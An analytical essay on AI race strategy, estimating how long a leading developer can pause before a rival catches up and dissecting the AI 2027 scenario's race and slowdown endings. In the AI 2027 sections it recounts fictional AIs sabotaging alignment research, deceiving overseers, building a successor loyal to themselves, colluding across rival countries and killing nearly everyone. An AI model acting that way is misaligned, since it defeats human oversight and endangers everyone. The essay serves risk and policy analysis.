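# Narrow Leads and the Cost of Pausing in AI Race Scenarios

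## The argument that only a developer with a lead can stop

An AI race is a competition, between companies or between states, to be first to build AI systems that do most intellectual work better than people. The usual contestants are the United States and China, and within the United States a handful of companies. Much of the writing about such races centres on one decision. A leading developer has a new model that already does much of the company's research. Its safety team has found worrying but inconclusive signs that the model may be working towards its own aims, and a rival is only a few months behind. Those in charge must vote on whether to stop using the model and halt capability research until the safety team knows more, or to carry on with closer monitoring. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) builds a detailed scenario around such a vote.

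The fear behind the vote is misalignment, where an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training but have no simple way to check its goals afterwards, so evidence of misalignment tends to be indirect.

The case against stopping rests on the rival. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a very short version of it in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): the United States can't pause because China won't, and if China were to pull ahead, "then nothing else matters". Companies reason about one another in much the same way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary and that no single company can afford to brake alone. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

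1. Finding and fixing misalignment takes time, and meanwhile the developer must hold back from building or using stronger models.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. Whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI gains lasting power over everyone else.
4. The rival's victory would be as bad as the danger from a misaligned AI, or worse.
5. Therefore a developer can stop only for as long as its lead lasts.

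In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct a similar argument as a prisoner's dilemma in order to attack it. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Their version explains why a country would race at all, while the version above concerns a leader that already has a reason to stop and wants to know how long it can.

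### How firm the premises are

Few people deny that repair takes time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this reason that developers, including Amodei's own company, Anthropic, should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. It is much less clear how much time repair takes. Safety research competes with a developer's other work for compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models, and nobody knows how much protection a given amount of compute provides.

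The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on that unknown. In Gan's scenario, the last and strongest model is about 57 times as dangerous per month as the regulator allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline for development is 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 before a rival would catch up. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, so Gan's figure comes from a forecasting group's judgements.

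Halting capability research might also delay the repair. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the view that researchers need more capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, to learn how to align them. The relevant evidence is what safety researchers say they would do with extra months, and whether that work needs stronger models than they already have.

The premise that the rival will carry on regardless treats its speed as fixed. Game theory and the record of what developers have promised and done can both help test that premise. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes it, arguing that a three-month halt to Anthropic's capability research, open to outside verification, would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the same. A commenter replies that Anthropic can make such a move only once,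 and that it would probably make a coordinated global pause less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a middle position, based on a model in which one company slows its research to the pace that would suit them all and its rivals slow too, but only part of the way.

The argument depends most on the premise about lasting power, which itself depends on a chain of further claims. The first concerns the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work yields a week and a half of progress. If better models raise the multiplier, and a higher multiplier produces better models sooner, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. A small lead at the start might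 then become a very large one. Finally, the leader would have to turn its better AI into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others.

Each step in this argument can fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. The commentator Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances. The best available evidence on whether a small lead brings domination comes from theories of economic growth and the history of earlier technological leads.

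The claim that a rival's victory would be at least as bad as losing control of AI is partly a value judgement, so measurement alone cannot settle it. Anthropic holds that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use a decisive advantage to make its rule permanent and worldwide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

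The short version of the argument overlooks that a rival using similar methods may also build a misaligned AI, in which case the rival does not win anything. This possibility makes a rival's triumph less plausible, but it also means that a leader who stops may only delay a catastrophe that the rival then causes.

Someone can accept all four premises without accepting the conclusion as it stands, because two equally bad outcomes may not be equally likely. If halting capability research for a year cuts the chance of losing control from 30 percent to 10 and raises the chance of a rival's victory by 15 percentage points, the halt is worth it, even if it uses up the whole lead. If it raises the chance of a rival's victory by 25 points instead, the halt is not worth it. The argument therefore depends on estimates of these probabilities, which people who state it in a sentence or two rarely give.

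The formal model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes close to the conclusion and shows what it depends on. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, the firm behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or the rival catches up. This is roughly the behavior recommended in the fifth line of the argument.

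But in the same equilibrium, firms that are exactly level also pause, provided they are not too far above the threshold. They can stop because the disaster would ruin both of them and because neither can win permanent power in the model. This suggests that the claim that only a developer with a lead can stop depends largely on the premise about lasting power, so if that premise is weak, developers without a lead can stop too.

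### Three things called the lead

People use "the lead" to mean a lag in time, a gap in capability or an advantage in compute. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability, and "lead" without qualification means this. The gap is the distance between the two developers' models on some scale of ability. The advantage in compute has more to do with what each side can do next than with what it has done so far. When Anthropic writes that democracies hold a substantial lead, it means a lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

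A made-up example shows how the three measures can give different results. In January developer A stands at 112 points on a test of research ability and developer B at 100. A has been gaining two points a month, so it passed 100 six months earlier, and its lead is six months. Then AI help speeds up both developers, so that A gains six points a month and B gains four. By July A stands at 148 and B at 124. The gap has doubled from 12 points to 24, but A passed 124 four months earlier, so its lead in time has shrunk from six months to four. If B has also opened new data centres and now owns more compute than A, B is ahead on the third measure.

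Someone can argue that A is pulling away by quoting the gap, or that B is closing in by quoting the lag. *AI 2027* gives three figures for August 2027. The Chinese project is two months behind the leading American company, has a research multiplier of 10 compared with 25, and has 10 percent of the world's AI compute compared with 20 percent.

The people voting need to know the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. None of the figures above quite measures this. In the example, B gains four points a month, so it would need six months to cover 24 points, two months longer than A's four-month lead.

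### The pause budget

A simple formula turns a gap into a budget of time. Let the gap be G months of progress at the leader's full speed. The follower moves at a fraction r of that speed, and the leader, after deciding to hold back, continues at a fraction f. Each month the follower gains r and the leader gains f, so the gap shrinks by r − f. It closes after

G / (r − f) months, if r is greater than f.

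If r is equal to f or smaller, it never closes. Take a gap of six months and a follower that moves at half the leader's full speed. If the leader halts all capability research, the follower draws level after 6 / 0.5 = 12 months. If the leader continues at quarter speed, that takes 6 / 0.25 = 24 months. The answer is sensitive to the follower's speed:

| Follower's speed | Leader stops | Leader at quarter speed | Leader at half speed |
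|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | Never |
| Three-quarters | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Full | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |

The same formula covers a safety tax, the speed or capability that a developer gives up by using a safer method. If the follower moves at half the leader's normal speed, the leader could adopt a method that halves its own speed and keep its lead indefinitely. The table does not show one drawback of a slowdown, which is that the leader keeps building stronger models while it tries to work out whether the present one is safe. In 24 months at quarter speed, it makes six months' worth of progress.

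The 12-month figure happens to match a published estimate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The formula assumes that China progresses at a steady half speed, while the paper expects China to slow down during the pause. It attributes much of China's progress to spillover, meaning progress that a follower gets from the leader through published ideas, theft, hiring or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Spillover shrinks as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, so r falls.

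Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what this does to the budget. Let the follower's own research advance at speed a, and let spillover close a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. After a full stop the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

is the ratio of spillover to own research at the moment the leader stops. For a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind and then needs 12 months to draw level, u comes to about 3.9, which makes spillover 80 percent of its progress at the start. On these figures the follower covers half the gap in under four months and needs more than eight for the other half. The change matters even more for a slowdown. A leader at quarter speed loses its whole lead after 24 months by the simple formula. By Gan's equations it is never overtaken, because a quarter of full speed is slightly more than the follower can manage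 unaided, but its advantage dwindles to about a third of a month's progress. A leader in that position has almost nothing left with which to pay for a later stop.

Compute growth, however, shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. If both sides halt capability research and the gap stays fixed, the follower still adds chips. In Gan's calibration, the time it would need to close the gap falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Catch-up time can therefore be shorter than the lead, presumably because the follower would retrace the leader's path with more compute than the leader had at the time.

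The formula also assumes that the developer knows G and that stopping does not change it. But a developer sees only its rival's released models, and the internal ones may be well ahead. Withdrawing a suspect model shrinks the gap immediately. If that model accounts for two months of the six-month gap, four months remain, and a half-speed follower catches up in eight months instead of 12.

A follower that catches up during a pause can still lose the race. Gan models a case in which the leader halts capability research for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes the leader, but then no longer benefits from spillover and slows to the pace of its own research. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6.

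## How AI 2027 sizes the lead and what its pause costs

People who argue against pausing rarely estimate how large the lead is or what would be lost by giving it up. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, estimates both. It has five authors and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It has two endings, which split at the vote on the suspect model. Because both endings are dated, a reader can work out how much time the pause loses and what makes up for the loss.

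### How China comes to be two months behind

In AI 2027, the leader is an invented American company, OpenBrain, and the other companies are three to nine months behind it. DeepCent, an invented Chinese developer, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project around DeepCent. AI 2027 considers more than release dates when estimating such lags. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but AI 2027 judges that the true gap was wider, since OpenAI presumably had a model about as good as R1 for a few months before o1 came out.

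In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, the model OpenBrain uses for its own research, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The theft gives DeepCent a better model and faster research, and DeepCent needs only about a month to run the model efficiently. Meanwhile, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, and its research multiplier rises to 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent's multiplier reaches OpenBrain's June level of 10 in August, which is consistent with the stated lag of two months.

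The theft also changes who the nearest rival is. In July the trailing American companies release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Judged by these releases, they are about six months behind OpenBrain, while DeepCent is only two months behind. DeepCent is that close largely because it stole OpenBrain's model, and its closeness makes a pause look impossible. Better security in February would probably have given the committee more time in October.

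AI 2027 projects that the lag will grow again after August. DeepCent progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, and China has just lost its last spy inside OpenBrain.

### Why the authors give China three to six months

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. The AI Futures Project responded with a blog post, *Why America Wins*, which argues that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028. The argument is mostly about chips. The group estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027.

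The lag is only six months despite a fivefold national advantage in compute because the race depends on how much compute a single project can use, and American compute is spread across several companies. The post puts Google at about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China gathers 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

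The group regards its assumptions as generous to China. It assumes that American export controls stay leaky, that China centralises almost all its compute within about a year, and that the United States hardly centralises at all. Making any of these assumptions less generous would widen the American lead. The group accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came later. It describes a slight American lead in 2027 that falls to almost nothing by 2030, and thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays mediocre.

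According to the post, algorithms give neither side much of a lead because they soon spread to the other. It says this is why the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of one another.

The post's argument about talent is weaker. It models a case in which AI systems enlarge the pool of researchers a thousandfold, each as productive as the best humans, and finds that progress speeds up only 25 times because experiments have to wait for compute. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would matter little by comparison. But if every doubling of talent has the same proportional effect, those figures imply that a fourfold increase would speed up progress about 1.9 times, which could cancel a compute advantage of 1.5 to two times. The real effect of extra people is probably smaller, since the thousandfold case also raises their quality. Even so,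 the post has a better argument, which is that China may have no talent advantage to begin with because the United States recruits from the whole world.

The post gives good reasons to expect a modest American lead, but it never converts a compute ratio into a number of months. The figure of "three to six months" is a judgement about what modest means. The scenario departs from that range. The lag is two months in August 2027, and in one ending there is no lag by December.

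The scenario's assumed lead over other American companies has held up less well. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are very close to each other, and that it is very wrong to depict a single front-runner with rivals three or more months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, largely conceded the point in the comments. He had come to see the race as closer over the previous six months, but still thought it a reasonable guess that one company would lead by a couple of months in a few years.

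*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant from the AI Futures Project, assumes a closer race. Going into 2027, two American rivals are one month behind OpenBrain, and China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. An American company that paused in this scenario would risk losing ground to other American companies well before China became a concern.

### The case for shelving Agent-4 and the case against

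By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to 50. Agent-4 is also working against the company, but nobody can prove it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests that the unaltered model was spending effort on sabotage. Probes that look for suspicious patterns in its internal activity keep raising alarms about deception and AI takeover, but such probes are known for false alarms.

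The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it has been tested further, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a successor that people can understand, even if that makes the successor less capable. The whole project depends on Agent-4, including the company's cybersecurity, and years of progress now take weeks. If Agent-4 is misaligned, continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover.

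Their opponents answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes on its data centres, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes some extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. An Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials decides, voting 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to continue in the other.

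In AI 2027, China seeks limits on AI, although both sides of this debate assume it would keep racing regardless. In August it raises arms control with American diplomats without success, and in October it joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause. A follower has more to gain from a freeze than a leader does, and neither government trusts the other to keep its word. Still, the lack of an agreement both governments would trust is a bigger obstacle in the story than any refusal by China to stop.

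In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and the company applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, but OpenBrain's managers ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race goes on. By then Agent-4 has designed a successor loyal to itself, which later makes a deal with China's equally misaligned AI. The two create a new AI together, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone, so OpenBrain gains nothing from having widened its lead.

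### What the pause costs, month by month

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stops using one model internally and continues capability research more slowly with other models.

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise in alignment, and they question isolated copies of the model about its past work. The copies cannot agree on a story and contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so it cannot plot much without someone noticing.

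Agent-4 sped up research by a factor of 70 and Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of 20, so OpenBrain loses about 70 percent of its research speed to the safety tax. It spends October training a less capable model than the one it had in September, while DeepCent does not pause.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national security, to shut down the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, but DeepCent still catches up by December. Safer-2, which is aligned and readable, arrives in January and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

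| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Shares of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 10 | not given | not given |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 20% and 10% |
| September 2027 | 50 | not given | 20% and 10% |
| October 2027, with Agent-4 | 70 | not given (two months behind) | 20% and 10% |
| October 2027, with Safer-1 | 20 | not given | 20% and 10% |
| December 2027 | level with DeepCent | level with OpenBrain | 50% and 10% |
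| January 2028 | about 70 | not given | 50% and 10% |
| February 2028 | 200 | 150 | 50% and 10% |

In the good ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a two-month lead but takes about three months to get back to where it had been, so it loses the lead before the safety work has succeeded. The scenario's notes say that OpenBrain "burned their lead". The company recovers by using the other American firms' compute. In the story, then, a two-month lead is not enough to cover the pause.

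That misreading is easy to make, because the threat from China drives so much of the plot. According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the scenario completely failed to make officials such as the White House's lead on AI take a pause seriously, since they already thought one might harm America in an arms race. Such an official could fairly point out that America lost its lead by pausing, but would also have to explain why everyone dies in the branch where America keeps its lead.

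### Checking the arithmetic

Between June and August, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25. If it rises steadily, it averages 17.5, so two months yield as much algorithmic progress as human researchers alone would make in 35 months. If OpenBrain had halted all capability research in August, DeepCent, at a steady multiplier of 10, would have made the same amount of progress in 3.5 months.

The formula G / (r − f) gives the same answer, as long as G is the gap measured at the leader's current speed. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes 35 months' worth of progress in 1.4 months. DeepCent moves at 0.4 of that speed, so it needs 1.4 / 0.4 = 3.5 months to make the same progress. Using the two-month lead for G would give five months, which is too long because OpenBrain was slower for most of those two months than at the end.

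Counting from mid-August, 3.5 months ends around the start of December, which is when AI 2027 has the two projects level. The match is partly a coincidence, because OpenBrain does not change course until October, when its multiplier has already risen past 50 to 70. DeepCent is still two months behind at that point, but those two months now amount to about 98 months of ordinary progress, which would take a project with a multiplier stuck at 10 almost ten months to make.

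DeepCent's multiplier would rise above 10, however. A project two months behind in October has the AI that OpenBrain had in August, which gave a multiplier of 25, and its multiplier keeps rising as it advances. If DeepCent progresses from there as fast as OpenBrain did, it closes the two-month lead between October and December, as in the story.

On the same figures, OpenBrain loses most of its lead on the day it changes models. Switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 returns its multiplier to 20, where it last stood in July. That sets OpenBrain back about three months and leaves it slightly behind DeepCent, whose multiplier has reached 25. AI 2027 itself has the lead disappearing a little more slowly, with the gap narrowing in November and closed in December. Either way, withdrawing the suspect model reduces the lead more than the slower research that follows. A company that halted training but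 could safely keep using its best model would lose much less of its lead.

If OpenBrain's multiplier rises from about 70 in January to 200 in February, it passes DeepCent's 150 less than two weeks before the end of February. OpenBrain's recovered lead is therefore under two weeks, compared with two months at the vote. The ratio of the two companies' multipliers has also fallen, from 2.5 in August to 1.33.

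These estimates roughly assume that a developer's multiplier measures how good its AI is. A company with half the compute would presumably be slower even without AI help, so a multiplier of 10 produces less progress at DeepCent than at OpenBrain. If DeepCent's unaided researchers worked at half the speed of OpenBrain's, the catch-up would take seven months instead of 3.5. American cyberattacks, which slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December, would also lengthen it.

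AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. The multiplier covers only the algorithmic half, but adding compute growth at its normal pace for both sides only changes the figure from 3.5 months to 3.4.

Diminishing returns could considerably shorten the time it takes to catch up. AI 2027 predicts that OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design, and a leader is easier to catch once its progress slows. AI 2027 describes its multipliers as "highly uncertain estimates", and says it is plausible that the advance from automated coders to AI that surpasses people at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than depicted. So although the dates are roughly consistent with the multipliers, that isn't evidence that either is right.

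### What the rescue depends on

By February OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, and American cyberattacks and the need to defend against them are slowing DeepCent by 40 percent. Even with these advantages, OpenBrain's multiplier is only a third higher than DeepCent's. At the old compute ratio of two to one, OpenBrain might have had almost no lead by then, though AI 2027 gives no figures for that case. The takeover also removes the American competitors, the nearest of which started the scenario three months behind and could have caught up during the pause.

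The takeover depends on the cooperation of the competing companies' leaders, who bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute in exchange for places in the merged organisation. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the takeover would be a political and legal nightmare if those leaders resisted. *AI 2027 Response* argues that the scenario overlooks how much the political influence of firms such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would complicate nationalisation. Kokotajlo's concession about the closer race strengthens this objection, because a company one month behind has far less reason to give up than one nine months behind.

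It is also unclear which company would get the chips. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, China secretly steals Agent-4 shortly before the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, and the United States falls behind within weeks, despite starting more than six months ahead. The President again uses the Defense Production Act, but this time the government sells most of OpenBrain's compute to a competitor whose model looks more trustworthy. A country can recover its lead this way, but the company that shut down its model does not, which could make a chief executive less willing to pause.

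Even with the takeover, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent is much smaller than it would have been if the company had received the same compute and kept Agent-4. A country can also consolidate its compute this way only once. AI 2027 estimates that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute but can bring only 50 percent together, and OpenBrain has all of that by November, so there would be no comparable reserve to offset a second pause. There is a political risk too, because control over the most powerful AI in the world ends up with a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, some of whom are tempted to use it to seize power.

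The timetable for the safety work is just as important. OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 and builds Safer-1 in October, and has an aligned successor, Safer-2, by January. AI 2027 explains the speed by having AIs do most of the intellectual work, which it estimates would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. If Safer-2 arrived in March instead, OpenBrain would get back to a multiplier of 70 a month after DeepCent had reached 150. Extra compute would have to make up for that gap too, and it might not.

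In the essay as published by MIRI, Harms finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending and calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two. AI 2027's account of how it was written partly supports that view. The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the vote and looked for the most likely route to a future in which people stay in control, which took several attempts. Because the slowdown ending was written to reach a good outcome, it can show what a successful pause would need, but not that a pause is likely to succeed. Even the warning was fortunate, since AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4.

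In April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence, and the case for trusting it is mostly the work of other AIs. Some of the staff beg for a delay. OpenBrain has recovered its lead, but it refuses because DeepCent is close behind, the same argument the committee rejected in October. The refusal does no harm because Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but the humans could not be sure of that when they decided.

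The last piece of good fortune is that DeepCent fails to align its AI. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for an alignment method that is supposed to reduce performance only slightly. In July 2028 the resulting AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources of space, and Safer-4 accepts. China's government falls in 2030, after its own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress protests.

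*AI 2027 Thoughts* lists, among AI 2027's more pessimistic assumptions, that a relatively small lead in capabilities would let a group conquer the world. Characters in the story believe this, but the slowdown ending illustrates it poorly. The United States prevails there because the Chinese AI changes sides, not because a narrow lead lets it overpower China. Had DeepCent aligned its model, the Americans would have faced a loyal Chinese superintelligence not far behind their own, with a robot army and nuclear weapons, and would have had to choose between a real compromise and a war.

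AI 2027 recommends neither of its endings and disagrees with many of the choices the characters make in both. It does endorse the vote to slow down over the vote to continue. That preference applies to a leader who has a two-month lead and an untrustworthy model already running its research. It doesn't address how a developer might avoid reaching that point with so small a lead.

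## Strategies that seek a one- to two-year lead to pay for caution

In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead gives the committee very little time to find out whether its model is safe. Some people conclude that the United States should have a lead of a year or two when it faces such a decision. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for this in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than any human.

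In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that a two-year lead instead of a two-month one "could easily make all the difference". With only two months, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, for fear that China would get there first. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by giving alignment research a large share of its compute or by delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion. That delay would use up a quarter of the lead if China kept following at the same pace.

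Aschenbrenner's plan for getting such a lead is mostly to keep China from stealing American algorithms. He expected them to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but thought the companies' security was so poor that China could easily take them. He considers a safety treaty fanciful while the race is close, since either side could gain a huge edge by breaking it. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

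Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion. That is a reason to want a long lead, but it also means a government would risk more by giving up each month. He describes what a government could do with its lead, but not what would make the government use it that way.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, similarly suggests that if the United States and its allies act now, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". American models were several months ahead at the time, according to both Anthropic and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

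In the version of 2028 that Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model that marks a sudden advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other version, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has put them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, its hackers have got further into American infrastructure, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries.

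The difference between the two depends on whether Washington stops Chinese companies from using restricted chips and distillation to keep up. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, and American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. For distillation, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts on American services. Anthropic wants more money for enforcement, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and a law making clear that such distillation is illegal.

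Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. The think tank CNAS (2025) also expected the capability gap to widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hampered China.

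Anthropic doesn't show how an 11-to-one advantage in compute becomes a lead of 12 or 24 months. Gan's model of spillover offers a rough check. In the earlier example, a follower six months behind, with a catch-up time of a year, owed about 80 percent of its progress to spillover. If chip controls ended all of the follower's own research but spillover continued at the same rate, the gap would settle at only seven and a half months, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. The United States would have to halve the rate of spillover for the gap to settle at 12 months, and cut it by three-quarters for the gap to settle at 24. Even with the larger cut, the lead would be only about 16 months after two years.

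These figures suggest that preventing distillation and theft would contribute more to a long lead than restricting chips, although Anthropic prioritizes chip controls. But the figures depend on a very uncertain catch-up time, and chip controls would probably reduce copying too, since distillation takes compute. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

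### What Anthropic would do with the lead

Anthropic's paper never says that anyone would use the lead to halt or slow capability research. It comes closest when it says a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. It also warns that in a close race companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would reduce that pressure, and Anthropic expects it to improve cyber defence, deter aggression and give the United States more influence over China, including on AI safety.

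In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, so nobody has used any of it for caution. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage". If the contest never ends, it is hard to say when a lead would be long enough to use this way.

Anthropic's chief executive has since called for a slowdown. In the September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is about the length of the lead in the May paper, but the essay presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain the time without sacrificing the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announces a delay to Anthropic's next training run. In it, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants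 to maintain export controls. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down now and keep its advantage over China, which lies in having nine times as much AI compute rather than in being a few months ahead in research. A slowdown doesn't use up chips, so on this view the United States doesn't need to build a longer lead first. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The leading American company's compute advantage would then be only 1.5 to 2 times, by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

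### Ding's doubts about the hurry

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges seven of Anthropic's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI. One is that the next two years will settle the competition. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic now predicts in its paper that it will arrive by 2028. Another is that armies will deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly, and electricity took decades to transform armed forces. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls bring less benefit and China has time to build a chip industry that future controls can't reach.

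A reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. Later events support the reader's view on the speed of research. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors. Armies may still be slow to adopt the results, so Ding's history remains a good reason to doubt that a lead in models would quickly bring military dominance. It is also a reason to give up some of a lead for safety. If a year's advantage in models takes a decade to change the balance of power, a country loses little by giving up that year.

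In ChinAI, Ding also questions whether a large American lead makes AI safer. He welcomes Anthropic's wish to work with China on safety, but argues that tighter chip controls will undermine such work, especially if governments later want to use features built into the chips to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls may be worthwhile despite this harm, but objects that Anthropic doesn't acknowledge it.

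### How much time going faster costs

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival down or by speeding up, but speeding up leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a developer doubles its pace, each generation of models is current for half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to work with it. Competition also pulls people and AI labour into capability research. Many safety methods test whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer feels unable to stop. Legislation and diplomacy can't simply speed up to match AI development.

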